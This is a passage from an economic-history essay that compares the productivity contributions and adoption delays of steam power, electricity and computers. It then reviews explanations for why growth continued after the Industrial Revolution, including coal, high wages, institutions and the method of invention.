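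These additional losses depend on the gap between what inputs cost and what they added. With no gap, the model gives no additional loss, and if only manufacturing had a gap, the 26.7 percent figure falls to 16.5 percent. But the gap does appear in the census data, which is enough to show that a social saving is not always an upper limit. Fogel's reasoning fails if a technology expands other industries that were too small to begin with.

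Hornbeck and Rotemberg report an even larger gap for American manufacturing in 1997. The same correction could therefore raise the estimated contribution of computers too, so it does not necessarily improve steam's relative position.

### What the estimates leave out

The steam and computer figures in the table leave out spillovers, the gains in other industries that the technology's owners are not paid for. Growth accounting counts these in the total factor productivity of the rest of the economy, together with unrelated improvements. The electricity figure includes spillovers because the economic historians Paul David and Gavin Wright had a way to estimate them. They compared manufacturing industries and found that productivity growth sped up more in the 1920s where factories had gone further in giving each machine its own electric motor. Their results imply 2.4 percentage points of extra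 productivity growth a year in manufacturing. Manufacturing was about 30 percent of the economy, so this comes to about 0.7 points a year for the whole economy in the 1920s.

Crafts could only estimate an upper limit for steam. He did this by assuming that steam caused all the growth of total factor productivity in cotton, wool and iron between 1780 and 1860, which came to 0.22 percentage points a year. Adding this to steam's direct contribution of 0.26 points in 1830–60 gives 0.48, still less than information technology contributed before 1995. Adding 0.22 points would greatly raise steam's near-zero contribution before 1830, but that figure is far too high for the earlier period, because inventors had developed the famous textile machines of the eighteenth century for other kinds of power, and canals had made Birmingham and Manchester into large industrial centres before the railways came.

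Steam's spillovers were probably greater after 1850, when engines supplied steadier power to large factories and steamships made foreign trade cheaper. Including these spillovers would raise the estimate of steam's contribution and place more of it after 1850. Nobody had reliable figures for the spillovers from computers either.

Improvements in quality also make the three technologies harder to compare. If this year's computer costs the same as last year's and is twice as fast, American statisticians count the extra speed as more output. No price series adjusted in this way exists for steam engines or electric motors. Crafts used British statistics, which did not make the adjustment, to estimate that it added nearly 0.2 percentage points a year to the computer figures. Without it, the contribution of information technology in 1974–90 would be roughly equal to his estimate for electricity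 and still larger than that for steam.

Crafts and Woltjer note that entirely new goods are harder to account for because they have no earlier price to compare with. Nobody in 1800 could buy a journey at the speed of a train, so a price index cannot show how much cheaper such a journey became. The gain is missing altogether from measured growth, and so from every technology's share of it.

The method also doesn't show how much slower growth would have been without the technology. If nobody had built railways, some of the money would have gone into canals, which makes the growth-accounting figure too high. But railways may also have encouraged investment that would not otherwise have happened, which would make the figure too low. Crafts and Woltjer raise a related worry about dividing growth between capital and technology at all. New technology makes further investment worthwhile, so some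 of the growth credited to capital would not have occurred without the technology.

### Why steam scores so low

Steam's measured contribution during the Industrial Revolution is the smallest in the table, even though it is the technology people most often connect with that period. Spillovers and price adjustments are too small to explain this. Part of the explanation is that there was little growth for steam to contribute to. According to Crafts and Woltjer, British labour productivity grew by only 0.2 percent a year in 1760–1800 and 0.3 percent in 1800–30, before reaching 1.1 percent in 1830–60.

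Historians used to estimate much faster productivity growth for the early nineteenth century. A 1981 estimate put growth in total factor productivity at 1.45 percent a year in 1800–30, while the latest estimate is 0.37 percent. The older figures gave too much weight to the fast-growing cotton industry and used an unsuitable price index. The size of this revision also shows how large the measurement error in total factor productivity can be.

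Many technologies drove Britain's productivity growth during the Industrial Revolution, and steam was a late and fairly small part of them until the railways. Cotton textiles alone accounted for about a quarter of the growth in total factor productivity between 1780 and 1860, or some 0.13 percentage points a year, while large parts of the economy, such as domestic service, hardly changed. Crafts (2004), in *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution*, found that technological change as a whole, including the new equipment it required, explains all of the acceleration in British labour productivity.

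Growth accounting may also be the wrong test of whether a change is radical. It measures how much growth came directly from a technology in a given period. If that technology makes later ones possible, the method credits the growth to the later ones. For example, power stations used steam to generate much of America's electricity, but the gains from electric motors are credited to electricity. Crafts (2021), in *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, argues that the Industrial Revolution mattered chiefly because it produced a new method of invention (a practice that speeds up later inventing), not because it quickly made workers more productive. Such a change would barely show up in the first few decades of growth accounts. Accounts drawn up in 1830, sixty years after Watt's engine, would have given no reason to think that steam was about to become important.

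## Why did the gains take decades to arrive?

American factories began to use electric motors in 1883, but their productivity did not take off until the 1920s. Steam took even longer, about a century from Watt's patent to its largest contribution to British growth, because steam engines were too expensive for most users for a long time. Electric motors became affordable much sooner, but manufacturers had to redesign their factories to get most of the benefit. Economists call this complementary investment, which is spending on the new buildings, skills, software and organisation that a technology needs to raise productivity.

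### Steam was slow to become cheap

Before Watt, the engines that pumped water out of mines burned about 30 pounds of coal to supply one horsepower for an hour. According to Crafts, Watt's engine needed 12.5 pounds, the high-pressure engines of the mid-nineteenth century needed 5, and those of the early twentieth century needed 2.

Watt's engines worked at low pressure. Engineers later realised that high-pressure steam could do the same work with much less coal, and Arthur Woolf pioneered such engines in Cornwall early in the nineteenth century. Coal was very expensive there, so the tin mines had the most to gain from saving it. The Lancashire textile mills had cheap coal, and high pressure did not pay there until engineers developed a better boiler in the early 1840s. Advances in the theory of heat explained why high pressure worked so well, but they came only after 1850.

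Crafts's figures for British industry show how long the water wheel remained a serious alternative to steam. The costs are for a Lancashire textile mill, except the 1760 figure, which is for a mine engine.

| Year | Steam power (horsepower) | Water power (horsepower) | Yearly cost of one steam horsepower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760 | 5,000 | 70,000 | £33.5 |
| 1800 | 35,000 | 120,000 | £20.4 |
| 1830 | 160,000 | 160,000 | £20.4 |
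| 1870 | 2,060,000 | 230,000 | £8.0 |
| 1907 | 9,659,000 | 178,000 | £4.0 (in 1910) |

Steam power cost as much in 1830 as in 1800, although prices in general had fallen. A water wheel burned no fuel, and British industry more than doubled its use of water power between 1760 and 1830. In the United States, where water power was also getting cheaper, steam did not become the cheaper choice for manufacturers in most places until the 1850s.

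In 1849 the American engineer George Corliss patented an improved steam engine whose valves adjusted the supply of steam to the load, so it used less coal and ran more steadily. Nathan Rosenberg and Manuel Trajtenberg, who studied its spread in the United States, argue that it allowed manufacturers to move from rural sites beside rivers to large cities, where workers, suppliers and customers were close together. These gains from location added to the savings in fuel, but they came late. The first Corliss engine in Britain dates from 1861, twelve years after the patent.

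Steam changed little inside the factory. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, points out that a steam engine drove machinery in the same way as a water wheel. Manufacturers switched because steam cost less, worked in every season and did not tie them to a river. Many early cotton mills ran on water, so the move of workers into factories had begun without steam, although Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, counts it as a reorganisation that steam required. The main obstacle to steam in manufacturing was the cost of the power itself.

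### Electricity needed a different factory

In 1880 a typical American factory had a single large steam engine or water wheel. It turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling along the length of each floor. Belts connected these to shorter shafts, and more belts connected the shorter shafts to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, even if only a few machines were in use. Just turning them took between a third and three quarters of the engine's power, and a breakdown could stop the whole factory.

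Manufacturers first used electric motors to turn their existing shafts. In 1895, one motor in the basement of a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, drove 1,200 looms. The mill could now get its power from a dam upriver, but the work on the factory floor stayed the same.

In the 1890s some factories began using several motors, each turning a short shaft for one group of machines. General Electric had 43 motors in about 40 workshops at its plant in Schenectady, New York. Managers could switch off a group that wasn't needed and put machines for related jobs in the same room. This system, called group drive, typically saved 20 to 25 percent of the coal. But energy was only about 0.5 to 3 percent of the cost of production, so the saving was less than 1 percent of total cost.

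The last step, unit drive, gave every machine its own motor, so factories no longer needed shafts or belts. Owners could arrange machines in the order of the work, install overhead cranes and better lighting, put up lighter buildings, and enlarge one department without stopping the others. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker reported that electric driving often raised output by 20 or 30 percent with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. That figure may be too high for the average factory, because it came from firms that had chosen to electrify, and Crocker had co-founded a company that made motors.

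The following figures for American manufacturing come from Devine's *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing* (1982). The last two columns are index numbers, with 1879 set at 100.

| Year | Electric motors' share of power for machinery | Steam's share | Output per hour of labour | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | Under 1% | 78% | 127 | 78 |
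| 1899 | 5% | 81% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 65% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 39% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 16% | 322 | 75 |

By 1919 electric motors supplied more than half of the power in factories, yet output per hour was growing no faster than before, and output per unit of capital had fallen by 30 percent since 1899. In the next ten years output per hour rose by 72 percent and output per unit of capital by 52 percent. The number of motors cannot fully explain this pattern, so the way factories used them probably mattered too. Nobody collected full figures on which factories had unit drive, in which each machine has its own motor. Devine infers from engineers' debates, machine designs and the supply of electricity that it became the most common system only after the First World War.

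### Why manufacturers waited

Unit drive had enthusiasts before 1900, but it also had disadvantages. Machines in a group rarely all needed full power at once, so one shared motor could be fairly small. With unit drive, each motor had to meet its own machine's peak demand, so together the motors often needed five to seven times as much capacity. Most machine tools still had pulleys for belts, and in 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30 percent of their models for unit drive. The cheapest and simplest motors ran on alternating current, but their speed was hard to vary, which ruled them out for many jobs until machines became more specialised.

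Cheap electricity also arrived late. In 1909 factories bought the electricity for 36 percent of their motor capacity from power companies and generated the rest themselves. By 1919 the purchased share had risen to 57 percent, as the power companies' large steam turbines brought down the cost.

The remaining obstacle was that the old factories still worked. Suppose that an old plant costs $10 per unit to run, while an electrified plant would cost $7 per unit to run and $4 per unit to build. An owner who has already paid for the old plant compares $10 with $11 and keeps it. A firm that needs a new plant has to pay for construction either way. If a plant of the old type also costs $4 per unit to build, that firm compares $14 with $11 and chooses electricity. Power companies therefore found it easier to sell to firms building new plants than to firms already generating their own current.

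*General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) treats the old plants as a major reason for the delay. In its account, electricity rates fell substantially after 1914–17, and a good climate for investment in the 1920s led firms to build new factories that could use unit drive from the start. Productivity growth then sped up in 13 of the 14 major manufacturing groups, which suggests a common cause rather than separate inventions.

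Changes in the labour market may also have contributed to the gains. War and then legislation ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 the hourly wages of industrial workers were 50 to 70 percent higher, relative to other prices, than ten years earlier. Employers had a new reason to save labour, and they hired more carefully. In *The Dynamo and the Computer*, David (1990) estimated that growth in motor capacity accounted for about half of the acceleration in manufacturing productivity. But David and Wright think that electrification and the new labour market reinforced each other, so electricity alone may not explain even that half.

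### Computers and the reorganisation of firms

In his 1990 article, David replied to economists who were disappointed with computers. He argued that computers in the late 1980s had spread about as far as electric power had in 1900, so it was too early to expect large gains. The comparison explains why firms might need time, but Crafts estimated that computers were already adding more to growth than steam ever had.

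Evidence from individual firms suggests that reorganisation mattered. In *Computing Productivity* (2003), Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt studied 527 large American firms from 1987 to 1994 to see whether those that added more computers also had faster productivity growth. The extra output associated with added computers was about enough to give a normal return on them when measured over one year, but up to five times as large when measured over five to seven years. Brynjolfsson and Hitt attribute the difference to changes firms made in how they worked during the intervening years. Some of it may be statistical, however, because errors in yearly data matter less over longer periods.

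Timothy Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2002) studied those changes in a survey of large American firms. Firms with more computers tended to give more decisions to teams and ordinary employees, and to hire more skilled workers. Computers also raised productivity more in firms that had made these changes. A well-run firm might both buy good computers and organise its work well, so the survey cannot prove that computers and reorganisation made each other more valuable. The results do fit the history of electrification, where a motor was worth more in a factory designed for it.

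### Makers and users wait for each other

A factory owner cannot make all the complementary investments alone. In 1904 the engineer F. B. Duncan complained that electric driving of machine tools would make no lasting progress until the motor and the tool "are designed for each other". But different firms often made the motors and the tools, and neither could be sure what the other would do.

*General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth"?* (Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, 1995) explains why the makers and users of a general-purpose technology invest too little in research. When the makers improve the technology, the users' research becomes more productive. When users find better applications, they buy more of the technology, which makes improving it more profitable. Each side pays the full cost of its own research but shares the benefit with the other.

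Suppose a motor maker and a toolmaker can each spend $10 million on a redesign. One redesign alone would create $12 million of value, and both together would create $30 million, because the new motor suits the new tool. The two companies split any gain equally.

| | Toolmaker redesigns | Toolmaker does not |
|---|---|---|
| Motor maker redesigns | Each gains $5 million | Motor maker loses $4 million, toolmaker gains $6 million |
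| Motor maker does not | Motor maker gains $6 million, toolmaker loses $4 million | Neither gains anything |

The motor maker and the toolmaker are each better off not investing, whatever the other does. So neither invests, although each would have gained $5 million if both had. A contract could solve the problem if the companies could describe in advance what each would invent, but usually they cannot.

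A further loss arises when a technology has many users. A printer who finds a new use for motors enlarges the market for them, which encourages manufacturers to make better ones. Better motors also help textile mills and machine shops, but the printer earns nothing from those benefits and so has no reason to consider them.

Suppliers of a new technology sometimes pay part of their users' costs. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company offered to lend motors to manufacturers and to do the engineering and installation for free. It could recover the expense by selling more electricity. A supplier that expects to lose its customers to a competitor has less reason to make such an offer.

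### Sowing, reaping and the productivity J-curve

In *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap* (1998), Elhanan Helpman and Manuel Trajtenberg modelled what this delay does to an economy. In their model, a new general-purpose technology is useless until it has the components that make it productive. People leave ordinary production to develop them, so output grows more slowly or falls. Once there are enough components, producers switch to the new technology, and output and wages rise.

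The order of events fits American manufacturing before and after 1919. But researchers and inventors are a small part of the workforce, so moving more people into research would not by itself cause a large slump. A larger slump would require ordinary firms to make complementary investments, such as training workers or redesigning their work. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) examines what happens to the statistics when such investments go unrecorded.

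A hypothetical firm has 100 workers, each of whom makes one unit of goods a year. It buys a new technology and, for two years, assigns 10 of them to redesign its procedures. Each of these workers completes one unit of redesign a year, and each completed unit adds a quarter of a unit of goods to the firm's output in every later year. The example leaves out the cost of the technology itself.

| Year | Workers on redesign | Goods produced | Measured productivity | Productivity with redesign counted |
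|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 10 | 90 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 10 | 92.5 | 0.925 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0 | 105 | 1.05 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0 | 105 | 1.05 | 1.00 |

Statisticians who count only goods see productivity fall by 10 percent in the first year and jump by 13.5 percent in the third. On a graph, the line dips and then rises past its starting point, roughly like the letter J. The last column treats redesign as both a product and a form of capital. In year 2, for instance, it adds the 10 units of redesign to the 92.5 units of goods, and subtracts the 2.5 units of goods that the previous year's redesign made possible. This leaves 100 units for 100 workers, as before. The workers were equally efficient throughout, but the statisticians didn't count the redesign work that later helped them produce more goods.

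Anyone who wants the goods still has to wait. The firm gives up 17.5 units in the first two years and then gains 5 a year, so it takes another three and a half years to make up the loss.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that US total factor productivity at the end of 2017 would be 15.9 percent higher if it included the unrecorded investment connected with computer hardware and software. The 2018 version of their paper puts the difference at 11.3 percent for the end of 2004. If both figures are right, official statistics understated productivity growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year between those dates. The gap was still widening more than thirty years after the personal computer appeared, perhaps because firms kept buying new software and reorganising around it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had to infer the size of the unrecorded investment from stock market values, which also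 rise when investors are too optimistic or a company gains monopoly power.

The J-curve also doesn't show whether a technology is about to succeed. If the redesign in the example had been worthless, measured productivity would have been the same in the first year. David and Wright similarly warn that the comparison between computers and electricity was a good reason not to dismiss computers too early, but did not show that a surge in productivity had to follow.

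### Did the delays get shorter?

Crafts estimates the delay at about 80 years for steam and 40 for electricity, and describes the effect of computers as quite fast by comparison. Kishtainy concludes that society has become better at using new technologies. That may be true, but the length of each delay depends on the starting date chosen.

| Technology | Starting point | Period of largest measured contribution | Delay |
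|---|---|---|---|
| Steam | Newcomen's mine engine, 1712 | 1850–70 | 138–158 years |
| Steam | Watt's patent, 1769 | 1850–70 | 81–101 years |
| Electricity | First sales of electric power, 1882 | 1920s | 38–47 years |
| Computers | First commercial computers, 1951 | 1996–2001 | 45–50 years |
| Computers | First microprocessor, 1971 | 1996–2001 | 25–30 years |

Steam took the longest from either starting point. Computers were faster than electricity only if the count starts with the microprocessor, which, like Watt's steam engine, improved on a technology that already existed. Computers' peak contribution was also much higher than electricity's, so they were contributing substantially well before they reached it. The evidence that delays shortened is therefore good from steam to electricity but weak from electricity to computers.

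The gains from computers arrived faster than those from earlier technologies partly because computer prices fell so quickly. Crafts notes that steam had nothing like Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip. The timing of investment may also have helped. Cave, Waterson and Battisti (2023), in *Economic Impact of Significant New Deployment of Infrastructure*, observe that railways and electricity networks need large investments before anyone can use them, whereas firms can buy computers a few at a time.

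Railways show that a large initial investment does not always mean a long wait for gains. Britain's first major line opened in 1830, and by 1855 the capital invested in railways equaled 30 percent of annual GDP. Railways contributed most to growth in 1850–70, only 20 to 40 years after that line opened. Merchants could send goods by train without rebuilding their warehouses or retraining their staff, whereas factory owners who bought electric motors got most of the benefit only after making much larger changes to their operations.

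The three kinds of delay also end in different ways. Physical delays last until engineers remove the obstacles, such as weak boilers or single-speed motors. Delays caused by cost ease as the new technology gets cheaper and the old equipment wears out, which can be slow because factory buildings last for decades. Organisational delays last while firms work out new methods, but later adopters can copy what the first ones learned. Henry Ford deliberately shared the engineering of his assembly line, and other manufacturers widely adopted it in the 1920s.

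Copying also helped Britain catch up with the United States in electricity. Parliament created the Central Electricity Board only in 1926, and most of the national grid was built between 1929 and 1933. By the end of the 1930s, British manufacturers used electric power about as widely as American ones. Yet total factor productivity in British manufacturing grew by only 1.9 percent a year in 1924–37, compared with more than 5 percent in American manufacturing in the 1920s. David and Wright suspect that education was part of the reason. American employers could hire high school graduates who learned new routines easily, while Britain's apprenticeships were in decline and no new system of technical schooling had replaced them.

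## Why did growth keep going after the Industrial Revolution?

Many societies adopted important inventions before 1750, and several prospered for a century or more, but none kept growing. The growth that followed the Industrial Revolution has lasted for two hundred years. Historians have attributed this to coal, wages, institutions, population and knowledge. Their explanations give steam anywhere from a large role to almost none, so they are also relevant to why electricity did not bring a change on the same scale.

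### Growth that faded

In 2002 the sociologist Jack Goldstone used the term "efflorescences" for long periods of prosperity that later faded. Examples include ancient Greece and Rome, Song China, the Islamic golden age and seventeenth-century Holland.

Under the Song dynasty (960–1279), Chinese craftsmen developed movable type, gunpowder weapons and the magnetic compass. Merchants used paper money, and some ironmasters in the north smelted with coal. Invaders took the north in 1127 and the Mongols had conquered the rest by 1279, so nobody can tell how long growth would have lasted in peace. But the inventions survived and China still did not industrialise in the following centuries, so coal, large markets and a run of major inventions were evidently not enough.

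New technologies also failed to produce sustained growth in Europe before the Industrial Revolution. The Nobel Prize's *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025), an account of the work that won Joel Mokyr, Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt that year's economics prize, charts income per person in England and Sweden from 1300 to 1700. Income hardly grew, even though Europeans adopted heavy ploughs, windmills and printing presses. Since the early nineteenth century, it has grown by about 1.5 percent a year in both countries, which doubles it every 47 years.

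Much of the growth before the Industrial Revolution came from trade. Mokyr (2020) points out in *Creative Destruction or Destructive Creation?* that such growth soon runs into diminishing returns. Once each region makes what it makes best, further trade adds little. Mokyr thinks only an expanding stock of useful knowledge can sustain growth.

### English growth began before steam mattered

The timing of English growth rules out some explanations and weakens others. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025) estimates total factor productivity in England from 1250 to 1870 using wages and population, which are among the best-recorded figures for such a long period.

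Wages alone would be misleading. They rose after the Black Death of 1348 because workers had become scarce, and the survivors had more land each. The simplest version of the model allows for this with one equation:

real wage = (1 − α) × A × (land ÷ workers)^α

Here A is total factor productivity, and α measures how much output depends on land. Bouscasse and colleagues estimated α at 0.7 from the change in wages and population during the Black Death. Halving the number of workers then multiplies wages by 2^0.7, a 62 percent increase, with no change in productivity. If wages rise by more than that, productivity has probably improved.

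England's population fell by half between 1300 and 1450. By 1630 both population and wages were almost exactly back at their 1300 levels, which suggests three centuries without lasting productivity growth. After that, the two began to rise together.

The fuller versions of the model include capital, and one also lets the importance of land change after 1760. The table shows total factor productivity growth in percent per decade.

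| Version of the model | Before about 1600 | About 1600–1800 | After 1810 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and labour only | 0 | 4 | 19 |
| With capital | 0 | 3 | 16 |
| With capital, and with land becoming less important after 1760 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

The last row is the preferred estimate, with plausible ranges of 1 to 4 percent for the middle period and 3 to 8 percent for the final one. The starting date of 1600 is uncertain. In the simplest version of the model, there is about a one-in-four chance that growth began after 1680, although support for 1600 is stronger in the fuller versions. Other historians disagree about the whole path of growth. Stephen Broadberry and colleagues found slow growth in income per person as far back as 1270, while in Gregory Clark's series productivity was no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth. Bouscasse and colleagues trace part of their disagreement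 with Clark to a calculation error in the better-known version of his series.

If the date is roughly right, steam did not start English growth. Newcomen's mine engine dates from 1712, and steam added almost nothing to measured growth before 1830.

Wages in the early nineteenth century show a similar pattern. According to *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts 2020), population grew by 1.13 percent a year between 1770 and 1820, more than twice the rate that the earlier economy could have sustained without wages falling. Under the old relationship between population and wages, this growth should have cut real wages by about 25 percent. Instead, real earnings rose by about 12 percent. British workers gained little, but the economy was already supporting population growth that would once have made them much poorer.

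But 2 percent a decade adds up to only about 50 percent over two centuries, which is no more than a temporary boom might achieve. If growth had stopped in 1800, historians might now group England with Song China as another example of temporary growth.

### Coal and the limits of land

The historian E. A. Wrigley argued that growth lasted because England escaped the limits of its land. Before coal, nearly all energy came from plants. Horses and oxen ate fodder, people ate food, and firewood came from forests. Wrigley's figures for England and Wales, in petajoules (a unit of energy), show how far coal changed this:

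| Source of energy | 1560 | 1700 | 1750 | 1800 | 1850 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals and people | 36 | 60 | 63 | 76 | 118 |
| Firewood | 22 | 23 | 23 | 19 | 2 |
| Wind and water | 1 | 2 | 4 | 14 | 26 |
| Coal | 7 | 84 | 141 | 409 | 1,689 |
| Coal's share of the total | 11% | 50% | 61% | 79% | 92% |

To get the energy of 1850's coal from wood, people would have needed about 75 times as much firewood as they burned in 1750.

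Coal already supplied half of all energy in 1700, before anyone had a working steam engine in a mine. People burned it to heat homes and to make salt, glass and bricks. Even in 1830, steam engines used only a small part of the coal mined in Britain. If Britain's engines, with a total of 160,000 horsepower, ran for 4,000 hours a year and needed as much coal as Watt's engines for the same work, they burned about 3.6 million of the roughly 30 million tons that British miners dug.

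But steam helped economies escape the limits of land in two other ways. Steam pumps let miners work deeper seams, which kept coal cheap. Before steam engines, coal could supply only heat, so all mechanical work depended on muscle, wind and water.

Bouscasse and colleagues estimate how much this loosened the economy's dependence on land. After 1760 labour and capital grew enormously, but land rents rose only modestly, which implies that extra output needed less and less extra land. In their preferred version, α falls from 0.54 before industrialisation to 0.29 by 1860. Accounting for this fall lowers estimated productivity growth after 1810 from 16 to 5 percent a decade, as shown in the last row of the first table. Most of the apparent acceleration in productivity growth therefore came from the weaker dependence on land.

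They credit this mainly to coal-fired steam engines, but their model does not include fuel separately. It also cannot distinguish the effect of steam from that of coke smelting, or from that of food and cotton imports, which would also have held rents down.

The model also shows how coal and invention worked together. In an economy that depends on land, higher incomes make the population grow faster, and the additional people push incomes back down. Wages settle where these two forces balance:

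logarithm of the long-run wage = µ ÷ (α × γ) + a constant

Here µ is productivity growth per decade, and γ measures how strongly population growth responds to income. The next table gives the long-run wage as a multiple of what it would be with no productivity growth. It uses a version of the model that allows for changes in the number of days people worked, with γ set to 0.09.

| Productivity growth per decade | Land as important as before 1760 (α = 0.49) | Land as important as in 1860 (α = 0.22) |
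|---|---|---|
| 3 percent | 2 times | about 4 times |
| 6 percent | 4 times | 19 times |

The first column of results fits the earlier periods of prosperity. A few centuries of modest invention could make a society two or four times as rich. If invention then slowed, population would catch up and wages would fall, but they would take more than a century to fall halfway back. In the second column, the same rate of invention has a far larger effect.

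But if µ is zero, the first term is zero however unimportant land is. On this model, cheap energy without continuing invention would have raised England's income once but not produced lasting growth. Coal greatly increased what invention could achieve, but something else had to sustain invention.

In *The Great Divergence* (2000), the historian Kenneth Pomeranz argued that England and China's Yangtze delta were about equally developed until the late eighteenth century, and that both were running short of land. England industrialised and the delta did not, he argued, because England could ease that shortage. It had coal near its towns and could import timber from the Americas, along with cotton and sugar grown largely by slaves. The Yangtze delta had neither advantage. If English productivity began to grow in 1600, the two regions may have diverged earlier than Pomeranz thought, but the evidence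 for that date covers only England.

### High wages and cheap coal

Inventors developed the spinning jenny, the steam engine and coke smelting in eighteenth-century Britain and nowhere else. In his 2009 book, *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective*, the economic historian Robert Allen argues that this was because such inventions were profitable only in Britain, where labour was expensive compared with coal and equipment.

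Suppose a machine costs 60 shillings a year to own and run, and saves 100 days of work. If workers earn 1 shilling a day, it saves 100 shillings in wages and is worth buying. If they earn half a shilling, it saves only 50, so nobody would buy it or have a reason to spend years inventing it.

Steam fits this explanation well. Early steam engines were so inefficient that they were profitable mainly beside coal mines, where coal was cheap. Without that cheap coal, engineers would not have gained the decades of practice that let them build better engines.

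Allen's evidence on wages has drawn strong criticism. Judy Stephenson (2018) studied the accounts of London building projects and found that many of the "wages" in the usual series were what contractors charged clients. The workers received perhaps 20 to 30 percent less. Jane Humphries and Benjamin Schneider (2019) collected the earnings of hand spinners, most of them women and children, and found that the spinners earned little, which would have given inventors less reason to replace them. Allen has disputed their findings.

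The criticism weakens the productivity estimates less than it weakens Allen's argument. Bouscasse and colleagues rely on changes in wages, and a wage series that is too high by the same percentage throughout would still give the same growth rate. Allen compares British wages with wages elsewhere, so that argument depends on the level being right.

Even with perfect data, high wages could not be the whole explanation. Britain's wages were high partly because its economy had grown in the seventeenth century, and Allen's theory does not explain that earlier growth. It better explains why inventors favoured machines that saved labour and burned coal. The incentive to save labour recurred in America after 1920, when higher wages gave manufacturers another reason to electrify.

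### Institutions and markets

In 1989 Douglass North and Barry Weingast traced English growth to the Glorious Revolution of 1688, after which the Crown could not tax without Parliament's consent. People have more reason to invest when their property is safe from the ruler.

The dates do not fit this explanation well. In Bouscasse and colleagues' simplest model, productivity had already risen by 34 percent between 1600 and 1680. It grew by 4.2 percent a decade in 1640–80 and 4.5 percent a decade in 1680–1810, so growth did not visibly jump under the new political order. Mokyr adds that the great wave of inventions began only in the 1760s, some seventy years after the Bill of Rights of 1689.

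Patents have a similar problem as an explanation. England passed its patent law in 1624, but inventors took out few patents, with no upward trend, until the number rose suddenly in the middle of the eighteenth century. The law was over a century old by then, so something else must have caused the rise. The Dutch granted 119 patents in the 1620s, their peak decade, and hardly any in the eighteenth century. Many important inventors never applied for a patent.

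Institutions may still have been necessary. Britain had no internal tariffs, unlike France before its revolution, so a district could specialise in skilled work such as watchmaking and sell to the whole country. That made it worthwhile to train more craftsmen. Parliament generally sided with manufacturers against workers who tried to stop new machinery, while governments and guilds elsewhere in Europe often gave in to them.

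Safe property and open markets help any invention, so none of this singles out steam. A single political event can't explain the start of growth either. Several other changes in the years around 1600 could help explain it. Printing had made books cheap, and more people could read. Henry VIII had broken up the monasteries' estates, and foreign trade was expanding. London grew from 55,000 people in 1520 to 475,000 in 1670. The economists Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson proposed in 2005 that Atlantic trade enriched a class of merchants who then demanded secure property rights. In their account, growth came before political reform, which fits the productivity estimates better than North and Weingast's order of events.

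### Population and education

Unified growth theory, which the economists Oded Galor and David Weil set out in 2000, explains both stagnation and modern growth with a single model. As in Kremer's model, a larger population produces more inventions. Faster technological change makes schooling more valuable, because educated people cope with it better. Parents then choose to have fewer children and educate each of them better. Population growth no longer cancels out economic growth, so income per person rises, and the better-educated children invent even more.

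In this theory, steam is one invention among many, and the change becomes radical when families change their behaviour. English families changed too late for this to explain the Industrial Revolution. The population rose from 6 million in 1740 to almost 20 million in 1860, and fertility began its lasting fall only in the late nineteenth century. The skills that early industry needed also had little to do with schooling. Mokyr, Morgan Kelly and Cormac Ó Gráda found them among artisans trained as apprentices.

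The theory is more convincing for the next stage, when electrical and chemical industries needed workers with more schooling and smaller families let incomes rise much faster. Even without smaller families, Britain could have grown richer, because population responded only weakly to income. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that doubling people's income raised population growth by 3 to 6 percentage points a decade.

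### A method of invention

The remaining explanation is about why inventions kept coming. The philosopher Alfred North Whitehead wrote in 1925 that the greatest invention of the nineteenth century was "the invention of the method of invention". Crafts sees a new method of inventing as the essence of the Industrial Revolution.

A practice that raises yearly productivity growth from 0.2 to 0.7 percent adds only 5 percent to output in its first decade, but about 65 percent in a century. By then it has added far more than an invention that raises output once by 20 percent. The British record looks more like the effect of faster yearly growth than of a one-time gain. Crafts found that total factor productivity growth rose only gradually, reaching 0.6 to 0.8 percent a year in 1830–60.

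Mokyr explains the new method by dividing useful knowledge into two types. Prescriptive knowledge is knowing how to do something, as in a recipe or a set of drawings, and propositional knowledge is knowing why it works. Before the Industrial Revolution, craftsmen mostly knew how to do things but not why they worked, so they could not tell which changes were promising. Some spent years on alchemy or perpetual motion. Philosophers studied nature but had little interest in workshops.

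A useful technique may not spread if no one can explain why it works. In the 1840s, the physician Ignaz Semmelweis found that far fewer mothers died when doctors washed their hands, but he could not explain why, and many doctors ignored him. The explanation came from the study of bacteria, which became possible after Joseph Jackson Lister's improved lenses of 1830 gave microscopes a clear image. *The Past and Future of Innovation* (Mokyr, 2025) includes this among several cases in which a new instrument led to new science, which then led to new techniques.

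Steam power came out of the same exchange. Evangelista Torricelli discovered atmospheric pressure in 1643, and Otto von Guericke built a vacuum pump soon afterwards. Their work suggested that the weight of the air could push a piston down if there was a vacuum beneath it. Denis Papin made a model steam engine in 1707, and Newcomen's engine used air pressure in this way. On this account, steam power was an early product of the new method, which would have mattered even without it.

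Putting knowledge to use required people with the right skills. Leonardo da Vinci drew a helicopter that nobody in his time could build. Eighteenth-century Britain had many craftsmen who could read a drawing, choose the right metal and make repairs. Manufacturers on the Continent hired them to install British machines. English watchmakers had been cutting the real price of watches by 1.3 percent a year since 1685, by dividing the work more finely and learning from practice.

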